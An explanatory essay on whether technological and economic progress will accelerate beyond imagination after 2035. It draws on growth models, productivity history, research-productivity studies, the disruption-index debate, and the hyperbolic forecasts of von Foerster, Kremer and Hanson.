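# Will technological progress after 2035 accelerate beyond what we can imagine, and how far can forecasts of it be trusted?

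## What does it mean to say that progress will become unimaginably fast?

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published *The Gentle Singularity*, a short essay about where artificial intelligence (AI) is taking the world. He wrote that the rate of technological progress "will keep accelerating" and that it is hard even to imagine today what people will have discovered by 2035. For example, scientists might solve high-energy physics one year and people might begin colonizing space the next. He expected this acceleration mainly because AI can do research, including research on AI, and could fit a decade's worth of research into a year or a month.

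The idea is much older than OpenAI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and called the resulting feedback loop an "intelligence explosion". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and thought our existing models of the world would then stop working. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil held that the pace of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace.

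Vinge's word for the turning point, the singularity, comes from mathematics, where it means a value at which a formula breaks down, typically by giving infinity. People now use it much more loosely, for a time when machine intelligence makes change too fast to foresee. They don't agree on how to recognise such a time, so no measurement can settle their disputes about whether it has begun. In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that we are already "in the singularity", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). By early December he was saying we were on the "eve" of it, according to Vice's *What Is 'The Singularity' and Should You Be Afraid?* In between, Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, published a lecture to the International Monetary Fund in *Import AI 477* (2026) and wrote that the singularity's early stages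 have evidently begun. Brian Jackson, an industry analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, would not say it had begun until AI sets its own goals and can sustain itself.

The underlying question has still become pressing, because AI systems now do some of the research. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about prime numbers. *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Earlier in the year an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have well-behaved solutions, and in May Anthropic's models wrote 80% of the company's new code, according to the essay *Is This the Singularity?* Altman told a conference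 on 1 December that when the year began, few people had expected AI to take on the hardest mathematics. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that he also predicted a further acceleration in 2027.

Computers can often check answers in mathematics and programming. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, pointed out that much recent AI progress has relied on training against such automatic checks, and that performance may level off where none exist. So it's unclear how far rapid progress will extend to drugs, power stations and factories.

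### Four claims in one

Someone who says that progress will become unimaginably fast may be making any of these claims, or several at once:

1. Progress continues at a steady percentage rate.
2. The percentage rate rises.
3. The rate keeps rising, with no limit anywhere near.
4. Nobody can foresee the result.

The claims that progress will continue at a steady rate, that it will speed up, and that it will be impossible to foresee need different evidence. A steady rate requires only that the recent past continue. A rising rate requires some new cause, which could raise the rate for a while and then run out. The speed of change doesn't determine how predictable it is. Computer chips improved very fast for decades, roughly on schedule, and even slow change can surprise everyone.

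Altman's essay moves between the four without saying so. "Keep accelerating" is a claim about a rising rate. But he also described progress as "one smooth curve", an exponential that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and any curve with a constant percentage growth rate looks like that. Something that grows 5% a year will add about 2.4 times its present size over the next 25 years, but it added only 0.7 times that size over the last 25. These two numbers are the same at every point on the curve, so the view ahead looks steep even though the percentage rate never changes. Altman was noncommittal about limits, saying that nobody knows how far beyond human-level intelligence AI can go. His line about 2035 is only about foresight.

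Altman wrote that in the most important ways the 2030s "may not be wildly different", since people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, replied that this is a very low bar, because people in 1000 BCE did all those things too. He also saw no reason why people should adapt smoothly to machines that outdo them at everything, since in the past they were adapting to tools. The first objection seems right, because we learn little about this century from a prediction that would have held in nearly any other. The second is harder to assess, since it depends on how capable the machines become and who controls them.

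### Steady, rising and runaway growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time. It can be slow, although people often use "exponential" to mean "very fast". A savings account that pays 2% interest grows exponentially. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson found that American output per person has also risen by about 2% a year on average for 150 years. Taken literally, then, a prediction that progress will become exponential describes the kind of growth we already have.

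Even Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress in a century requires only exponential growth. If the amount of progress per year is twice today's for the first decade, four times today's for the second, and so on, ten decades add up to 20,460 years of progress at today's pace. When yearly gains double every decade, the total eventually grows at a constant rate of about 7% a year. Kurzweil also made a stronger claim, that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially. It helps to ask whether an "accelerating" quantity is gaining a larger amount each year, as anything growing exponentially does, or a larger percentage each year.

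Superexponential growth is growth whose percentage rate itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth is an extreme form of it, in which the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. A common way to write down both the ordinary and the extreme case is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{p}$$

where $A$ is the level of technology or output, $k$ is a constant, and $p$ sets how strongly the present level feeds back into further growth. With $p = 1$ the growth is exponential. With $p$ above 1 it is hyperbolic, however small the excess.

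Suppose $p = 2$ and an economy grows at 2% a year in 2035. Its growth rate is proportional to its size, so when it has doubled, it grows at 4% a year. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, and the third a little over six. The economy doubles infinitely many times before 2085, which is the year of the singularity in the strict sense.

A rising growth rate need not lead to infinity on a definite date, though. Ord's example is a quantity that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the growth rate rises forever, yet the quantity is finite on every date. The formula reaches infinity on a definite date if each doubling in size multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor above one. If each doubling only adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, such as one percentage point, growth still accelerates forever but never reaches infinity.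 The equation above leaves out this second possibility, so a modeller who starts from it will conclude that all superexponential growth leads to a singularity.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Kurzweil didn't; he wrote that growth rates would stay finite, though extraordinarily large. People who use hyperbolic formulas generally believe that the curve fits for a while, until something intervenes. On one path Ord finds plausible, growth starts at the speed of human research, and its rate rises as AI takes over the work. Growth then settles into a much faster exponential, because each round of improvement still takes some minimum time, and finally flattens out. So "no near limit" is more useful as a claim about dates, such as that nothing will stop the rise in growth rates before 2060.

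### What the rates would do between 2035 and 2060

Economists usually track the whole process through gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. The table sets GWP at 1 in 2035 and shows what it would become at different growth rates.

| Growth from 2035 | Time to double | GWP in 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | 1.6 |
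| 5% a year | 14 years | 3.4 |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | about 700 |
| Hyperbolic, starting at 2% | 25 years at first, then half as long each time | 2 |

World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, a little faster than output per person in the richest countries, because the world's population is also growing and poorer countries are catching up. At 3%, output would roughly double between 2035 and 2060. At 5%, people would notice the difference within a decade or so, but the world would still resemble a fast-developing country of the late twentieth century. At 30%, the economy of 2060 would produce as much every twelve or thirteen hours as the world did in all of 2035.

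The first three rows are all exponential. After 25 years the hyperbola is still behind steady 5% growth, though it grows much faster later. Over that period, the size of the growth rate matters far more than whether the curve is exponential or hyperbolic. But for growth to rise from 3% to 30%, there would itself have to be a superexponential period.

The usual threshold for "explosive growth" is 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent growth rate of gross world product (GWP). Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define it as GWP exceeding 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. Comparing GWP with its earlier peak excludes recoveries from a collapse. If a war halved world output and the world rebuilt within two years, output would grow by more than 30% a year without any new technology.

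Forecasts of how AI will affect growth vary widely. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years in total, with people who think growth of 30% a year is plausible. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns several such views into yearly growth paths, starting from a trend of 2.07%. In one, AI adds 7% to output over a decade and growth returns to trend in 2036, which leaves the world richer but progressing no faster than before. In another, the growth rate rises linearly to 18% by 2045. Output on that path grows by about three-quarters in the first ten years and nearly quadruples in the next ten, so someone halfway through would have seen only a small part of the change.

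Even ordinary, steady growth is enough to make the distant future hard to picture. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, quotes the historian Ian Morris, who observed that growth of 3.5% a year for another century would make the world economy about 30 times bigger. He said it could not get there by simply scaling up what exists now. A world 30 times richer would have to make different things in different ways, and few people could describe it today.

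GWP measures output, which can rise just because there are more workers or more machines. To track technology more closely, economists use total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. If output rises by 3% and additional workers and equipment account for two percentage points of that, productivity has risen by about 1%. This measure is rough because, as a remainder, it also includes the effects of better management and errors in the data.

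Direct measures of technology have a different problem. The choice of scale can determine whether progress looks steady or accelerating. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale. The same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Some scales also reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes at a task becomes infinite once it stops making them.

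People's sense of their own speed is a third kind of evidence. Altman reported that scientists already say they are two or three times more productive with AI. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether their wages shouldn't then be two or three times higher. Mowshowitz reprinted the exchange along with a chatbot's reply that pay lags years behind output because of contracts and bargaining. That reply is reasonable, but it means that wages can't confirm the claim for some time.

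### Knowing in advance

Whether progress will accelerate is a separate question from whether anyone can foresee it. Vinge and Kurzweil both expected a dramatic acceleration, but Vinge thought it would make the future impossible to foresee, while Kurzweil believed people can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life afterwards. An unforeseeable break could also come without any earlier acceleration in the economic data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has said that he mainly expects growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, in which case a person watching gross world product would get no warning.

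One way to judge such predictions is to take the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out before considering the details of the case at hand. For a claim about 2050, these might be earlier predictions of technological revolutions or earlier periods when growth sped up. The two groups may well lead to different forecasts, and choosing between them takes judgement.

The other test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and results. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Checking this takes many forecasts whose dates have passed, so it is slow when the forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, is long. Someone who makes predictions in 2035 about 2060 must wait 25 years to score them.

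## Has technology been advancing faster over the past two centuries?

Technological progress has sped up over the past two centuries as a whole. Economic growth in the leading countries was close to zero for most of history and rose during the nineteenth century. Whether technology has kept speeding up since then depends on the measure. Output growth in the richest countries has not risen lastingly over the past hundred years, while computing improved at a rising rate for most of the twentieth century.

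### Output and productivity

The steadiest series is American income per person. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reproduces a chart by the economist Charles Jones comparing this series since 1870 with a line rising 2% a year. Income stays close to the line except during the Great Depression and the rebound during and after the Second World War. Electric power, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet all spread over the period charted, but none of them visibly changed the trend. This may be because even great inventions have little effect on the growth rate, or because growth would have slowed without them.

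Income per person is a loose guide to technology because it also rises when people work more, as happened after 1970 when many more American women took paid jobs. Output per hour is a better guide, and it has grown much less steadily. The economist Robert Gordon (2016), in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, found that it grew by 1.50% a year from 1890 to 1920, 2.82% from 1920 to 1970, and 1.62% from 1970 to 2014. Better education and extra equipment contributed about the same amount in each period, so all of the additional growth in the middle period came from total factor productivity, which grew almost three times as fast as before or after. His book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* puts total factor productivity growth at 1.89% a year for 1920–70 and 0.64% a year afterwards.

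Gordon's explanation is that some inventions matter more than others, and that an unusual number of the important ones arrived together in the late nineteenth century. Electricity and the internal combustion engine changed food, housing, travel, health and work. Since 1970, he argued, the big advances have mostly been in entertainment, communication and information processing. Computers raised growth in output per hour to 2.26% a year between 1994 and 2004, but it averaged only 1.38% in the other years from 1970 to 2015. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025) reports a similar slowdown, from 2.3% a year between 1947 and 2007 to 1.6% since.

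Economic statistics miss much of what digital technology gives people, such as free maps and video calls, but this could hide an acceleration only if they were missing more each decade. Gordon argues that they missed even more before 1970, when they left out most of the value of clean running water, indoor bathrooms, and the fall in infant deaths from 22% of births in 1890 to less than 1% after 1950. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work Gordon cites, found that putting a value on longer lives triples the growth of output per person in both 1900–1929 and 1929–1950. Correcting the statistics for health would therefore make the mid-century peak higher.

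Invention may not fully explain the peak. Gordon credits part of it to higher wages and shorter hours in the 1930s, and to what factories learned from wartime production. Crafts points out that private research and publications on new technology declined during the war. Better organisation of work also raises total factor productivity, even without new inventions.

Economists also disagree about whether productivity grows exponentially. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argued that it rises by a roughly constant amount each year, which is the case $p = 0$ in the equation $dA/dt = kA^p$. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it has reached 200. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive*, tested the idea on American data with a statistical method that gives each model a starting probability. The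 method selected constant amounts over constant percentages even when they gave constant amounts a low starting probability.

Philippon argues that the acceleration of the past two centuries came from two jumps in the yearly gain, in the early 1800s and around 1930. Between jumps, the percentage growth rate drifts down towards zero. Philippon found that American gains have been stable, while those in the euro area have shrunk since the late 1990s. Gordon's figures imply a worse American slowdown, with the yearly gain itself about 40% smaller after 1970 than in the previous fifty years. On both accounts, the percentage growth rate has fallen since the middle of the twentieth century.

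### Individual technologies

Individual technologies have improved far faster than the economy as a whole. The most famous example is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel, who noted in the 1970s that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones estimates that desktop computer users now have 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s. That is about 27 doublings in around 50 years, so the two-year pace has roughly held.

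Other technologies have improved at different rates. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) lists yearly improvement rates of 65% for sending information through optical fibre, 50% for wireless, 43% for storage on chips and 14% for sending information over electrical cables. Adjusted for inflation, solar panels cost over $100 per watt in the mid-1970s and less than 50 cents by 2019. Lithium-ion battery cells became about 97% cheaper between 1991 and 2018. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and about $1,000 by 2019. That cost fell unevenly, dropping almost a thousandfold between 2007 and 2011, when new kinds of sequencing machine took over.

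According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), Béla Nagy and colleagues tested how general such patterns are by fitting several formulas to prices and production volumes for 62 technologies, mostly in energy, chemicals and information technology. One was a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The two are hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially, as it often does. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews many studies of this kind and concludes that individual technologies generally improve at a constant yearly percentage over the long term, which is fast in many cases but isn't acceleration.

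Information technology is the main exception. The computer scientist Jim Gray, in *What Next* (1999), found that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every seven years before the transistor, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines built across the twentieth century and found that the doubling time fell from three years to two, then to one. Nagy and colleagues, in *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (2011), examined six long data series on storing, sending and processing information, and rejected a constant growth rate in all six.

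These results are fairly strong evidence that progress in computing sped up over the twentieth century. The early figures are rough, though, as the gap between Gray's doubling time of seven years and Kurzweil's of three suggests. Both men were writing around 2000, so their data can't show whether doubling times kept shrinking after that, but the transistor counts suggest they didn't.

The economy can keep growing at its old pace even when a few fields advance very fast. An industry that makes up 5% of the economy and raises its productivity by 20% a year adds one percentage point to overall growth. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark, whose work Gordon discusses, more than 80% of corporate research spending is in industries that produce less than 5% of total value. Services produce about 80% of total value. Clark thought workers from the fourteenth century could do many of today's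 jobs in cooking, serving food and cleaning with very little training.

### The rising cost of each advance

A steady rate of improvement can hide a large change in the effort behind it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find*, started from a simple identity:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

If the growth rate holds steady while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers across fields by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. It then compares this estimate with the rate of improvement in particular products and industries, in individual firms and in the American economy as a whole.

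Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has declined nearly everywhere they looked. Computer chips are their clearest case. Maintaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the whole economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years.

This finding weakens the common argument that progress must accelerate because each generation of researchers has better tools. Chip designers in the 2010s had vastly better computers than those in 1971, and the figure of 18 already includes whatever help those computers gave. The problems became harder faster than the tools improved. The finding also means that past growth was not self-sustaining, because it required an expanding research workforce. If that workforce stops growing, progress should slow, unless something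 else starts doing the research.

Bloom and colleagues use "harder to find" in a special sense, because they count a constant percentage gain as a constant amount of new ideas. Between the early 1970s and the 2010s the number of transistors on a chip rose about a millionfold, so each researcher was adding tens of thousands of times more transistors per chip than before. If technology naturally advances by constant amounts, as Philippon believes, then research productivity by their measure will fall even when researchers are as good at their work as ever. Anyone hoping for faster percentage growth still has to account for the rising research effort it requires.

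The most direct recent challenge is *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, by Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026). They agree that American firms' research spending has roughly tripled since 1977 while growth in sales per worker has stayed about flat. But they study separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth, using patents to measure ideas. Between 1977 and 2017, patents per dollar of research rose across all American firms. They fell among publicly listed companies, which earlier researchers had often relied on for data and which now account for a smaller share of patents.

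Fort and colleagues also looked at how a firm's patenting changed when it raised its research spending. Early in the period, a 10% increase in spending went with about 2.6% more patents, and by the end with about 4.8% more. Firms whose patents grew faster also saw faster growth in sales per worker, and that link did not weaken. But the growth that patents couldn't account for declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, though their data don't rule out other explanations, such as regulation or changes in competition.

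Patents are an imperfect measure of new ideas. Firms may patent smaller steps than they used to, or the discoveries that matter most for growth may go unpatented. Fort and colleagues checked the first possibility in two ways, by counting only breakthrough patents and by weighting patents by how often other firms cite them. The trend still rose. They acknowledge the second possibility. Their results cast doubt on the claim that researchers are running out of things to discover, but they don't show that more research has led to faster growth.

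### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in the journal Nature that papers and patents had become far less likely to break with earlier work. They used 45 million papers, 3.9 million patents and a measure called the CD index:

$$CD = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

Here $N_F$ is the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its references, $N_B$ the number that cite both, and $N_R$ the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means later researchers stopped citing what came before, and a score near −1 means the paper strengthened the existing line of work. Between 1945 and 2010 the average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences.

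If a database lists no references for a paper, $N_B$ and $N_R$ are zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) found that a bug in plotting software had left about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with this score out of the original charts, though the averages included them. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers and 100 patents listed without references and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have some. Such entries became rarer as records improved, and removing them almost eliminated the decline for papers and shrank it considerably for patents.

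Nature published a version of the critique in August 2026 under the milder title *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*, together with a reply. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk object that a fifth of the works the critics had matched to other databases were not research. These included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and some *Curious George* books. They also ran the critics' statistical model on their original data and still found a drop of 0.082 for papers, close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

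The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A drop of 0.082 is large for this index, but it is only about a fifth of the fall that Park and colleagues first reported. Their original result therefore greatly overstated the decline, though a smaller decline may be real. Even that is uncertain, because papers now cite many more references than they used to. Alexander Petersen and colleagues argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) that this alone lowers the index. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, their reanalysis suggests that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Larrègue and Gingras reject the measure altogether in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026).

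Even a real decline would be weak evidence about the speed of progress. According to a summary of the dispute from INSEAD, Park's business school, breakthroughs still happen but make up a shrinking share of a rapidly growing literature. If the number of breakthroughs each year stays the same while ordinary papers multiply, the average falls even though science moves no more slowly. Vincent Ginis, who led the critics' research, cautioned in VUB's *More nuanced view decline in scientific innovation* that correcting the errors doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking.

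### Kurzweil's law and the milestone charts

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the best-known argument that all these measures miss a deeper acceleration. He argues that an evolutionary process speeds up through feedback, because it uses the best methods from one stage to build the next. Success also attracts more resources, which speeds it up further. Each method eventually reaches its limits, and another takes over. In computing, he counted five such methods: mechanical calculators, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and something else to replace it.

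Kurzweil argued that progress accelerates in far more than computing, citing the shrinking gaps between great events. Early life took billions of years to develop, humanlike species took millions, and the first human tools took tens of thousands. He thought that by 2001 major shifts were taking only a few years each. If the pace had kept doubling every decade, as he expected, progress in 2026 would be between five and six times as fast as in 2001. There is no sign of such an acceleration in American productivity growth.

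Charts of such milestones usually plot the time until the next event against how long ago each event happened, with both on scales where each step is a factor of ten. The points fall roughly along a straight line towards the present. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* describes this pattern as a hyperbola and gives around 2045 as the date the singularity hypothesis suggests. It then examines whether such calculations can date a turning point at all.

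People remember the recent past in more detail, which can make progress appear to speed up. Suppose a historian picks one important event from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which looks like acceleration. A historian in the year 1500 who picked events the same way would have found the same acceleration leading up to 1500. Combining lists of important events from many authors doesn't remove the problem if all of them wrote recently. It is also hard to justify counting the evolution of cells and the invention of the telephone as one event each.

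The physicist Theodore Modis reached the opposite conclusion from the same kind of data. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, he combined milestones from thirteen sources, including his own list, and fitted a logistic curve to them. This S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, is steepest halfway up and then levels off at a ceiling. In his fit, the rate of change peaked around 1990.

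In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis checked this forecast after twenty years. An exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. His S-curve put the next one around 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. This test is weaker than it seems because the dates on his list are mostly averages over clusters of related events, as Modis notes, and a cluster is hard to recognise while it is still forming. A historian in 2060 might well date a milestone to the AI systems of the 2020s, somewhat later than the exponential trend predicted but somewhat earlier than the S-curve did.

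Modis (2011) also argues more generally, in *There Will Be No Singularity*, that every real exponential is the early part of some S-curve, and that a curve can look explosive only until it reaches about 13% of its ceiling, when less than an eightfold increase remains. He may be right that every process has a ceiling, but the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about how high it is. Kurzweil already accepted that each method levels off, but claimed that new ones keep arriving, as they did in computing for a century. Modis's argument rules out infinite growth, which Kurzweil never predicted, but leaves open whether growth could speed up a great deal before 2060.

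### Which measures sped up

| Measure | Record | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| American income per person | About 2% a year since 1870 | Steady |
| American output per hour | 1.50% a year, then 2.82%, then 1.62% | Sped up, then slowed after 1970 |
| Most individual technologies | A constant percentage a year, different for each | Steady |
| Computing power per dollar, to about 2000 | Doubling time fell to one year | Sped up |
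| Percentage improvement per researcher | Down more than 18-fold for chips since the early 1970s | Slowed |
| Patents per dollar of research | Rose from 1977 to 2017 | Sped up |
| Disruptiveness of papers | Small decline or none | Disputed |
| Milestone lists | Depend on who chooses the events | No reliable trend |

The economy-wide figures deserve the most weight in judging Altman's claim because they cover everything people make, while the computing trends cover only a small part of it. Extending the economy-wide trend gives growth in output per person of 1% or 2% a year through 2060. But the same method would have missed both jumps that Philippon found. Anyone who expects an acceleration after 2035 has to argue that AI will cause another jump, which computers have not done so far.

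## Does the whole of economic history point to an explosion?

Growth in the world economy has sped up over thousands of years. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took millennia. On that timescale, two centuries of fairly steady growth in the leading countries could be a pause in a much longer acceleration. Several researchers have fitted a single hyperbola to the long record of population or output, and the best-known of these curves reach infinity before 2050.

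### The formula

The basic assumption is that a bigger economy grows faster. If $Y$ is world output, this becomes

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = aY^{1+b}$$

which is the earlier equation $dA/dt = kA^p$ with output in place of technology and $1+b$ in place of $p$. Dividing both sides by $Y$ gives a growth rate of $aY^b$. The earlier example with $p = 2$ is the case $b = 1$. With $b = 0.5$, doubling the economy raises the growth rate by about 41%, for instance from 2% to 2.8%.

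To find the path over time, move everything containing $Y$ to one side and integrate. The result is

$$Y^{-b} = ab(T - t)$$

where $T$ is a date that depends on the size of the economy at the start. As $t$ approaches $T$, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, which is possible only if $Y$ goes to infinity. Substituting this into the growth rate $aY^b$ gives

$$\text{growth rate} = \frac{1}{b(T - t)}$$

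So the growth rate depends only on $b$ and the number of years left before $T$. This makes the hyperbola easy to test, because any choice of $b$ and $T$ implies a growth rate for this year.

### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, applied the formula to the number of people. They worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded, because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might be better at overcoming nature and grow faster. They gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, tried to weed out any that merely copied others, and found that this curve fitted them:

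$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a $b$ of almost exactly 1. The estimates differed from the curve by about 7% on average, and the date at which the curve reaches infinity had a margin of error of 5.5 years. Von Foerster and colleagues chose Friday, 13 November 2026, as that date. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, according to the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020). They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

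The date was a joke, but the curve stayed fairly close to the actual population for three decades. It gives 3.97 billion people for 1980 and 5.03 billion for 1990, while the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) lists actual populations of 4.45 billion and 5.33 billion. The population fell below the curve around 1993, according to International Business Times UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). For November 2025, a year before the predicted doomsday, the formula gives 179 billion people. There were about 8.3 billion around the time the date passed, according to TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*.

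The trend had broken much earlier. Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* puts the peak in population growth at 2.1% a year in 1970. During the 1980s the formula required growth of about 2.4% a year, but Kremer's figures show 1.8%. For more than twenty years after growth fell behind the formula, total population stayed near the curve and seemed to confirm the trend, but only because it had started out above the curve.

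Population growth slowed because people stopped having more children as they grew richer. For most of history, better farming and medicine meant that more children survived. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that as death rates fell further, couples chose to have fewer children, especially once they had contraception and lived in cities. Von Foerster and colleagues wanted governments to halve the birth rate and mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children. The world's birth rate has fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, mostly without such taxes. The United Nations expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

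### Why more people might mean faster progress

Von Foerster and colleagues had a curve but only a loose explanation for it. Kremer supplied an economic one. It costs the same to invent the plough whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everybody can use them all. So the growth rate of technology is proportional to population:

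$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = gp$$

where $A$ is technology, $p$ is population and $g$ is the inventiveness of each person. (A dot means the change per year.)

The second half of the argument comes from Thomas Malthus, who held that people multiply until they are back at a bare living. Suppose output is $Ap^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ below 1 because the amount of land is fixed. Income per person is then $Ap^{\alpha-1}$. If it always returns to the same low level, population has to grow $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as fast as technology. With $\alpha = 2/3$, for example, a 1% improvement in technology feeds about 3% more people. Combining the two halves gives

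$$\frac{\dot{p}}{p} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

so the growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is the hyperbola with $b = 1$.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Population growth was below 0.001% a year before farming, about 0.04% from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, about 0.07% from then until 1600, and 2% in the 1960s. When Kremer estimated $b$ from the data, he got values from 0.9 to 1.4.

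To test whether population drives invention or technology accelerates by itself, Kremer compared regions that had lost contact with one another. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World. If population drives invention, then the larger a region's population, the further its technology should have advanced by 1500. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, whose people had no boomerangs and had lost the ability to make bone tools. If size made no difference, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 24. The result is suggestive, but it rests on only four cases, and the regions also differed in soil, climate, and the plants and animals available to farmers.

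Kremer's theory also accounts for the break in the trend. As technological progress speeds up, technology eventually improves faster than the population can grow, so incomes rise above subsistence. Once incomes are high enough, people have fewer children and population growth slows. Kremer published this explanation in 1993, more than twenty years after population growth peaked, so he did not forecast the break. Future progress depends on how hard inventions become. If each invention makes the next harder, as Bloom and colleagues found for recent decades, technology can keep improving at a steady pace only while the number of researchers keeps growing.

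### Hanson's jumps

The long acceleration may not be one smooth curve. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) described two million years of world output as three periods of steady growth: hunting, farming and industry. Output grew about a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before, and each period multiplied it by a few hundred. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson put the present doubling time at about fifteen years, roughly a sixtieth of what it was under farming.

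If the pattern continues, another mode should follow. World output has grown about a hundredfold since 1820. If the industrial mode also ends after growth of a few hundredfold, it has only a few doublings left. Hanson concluded that a new mode might appear within a century, with the economy doubling in days. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expected the economy to double every month or faster, after a transition of less than five years.

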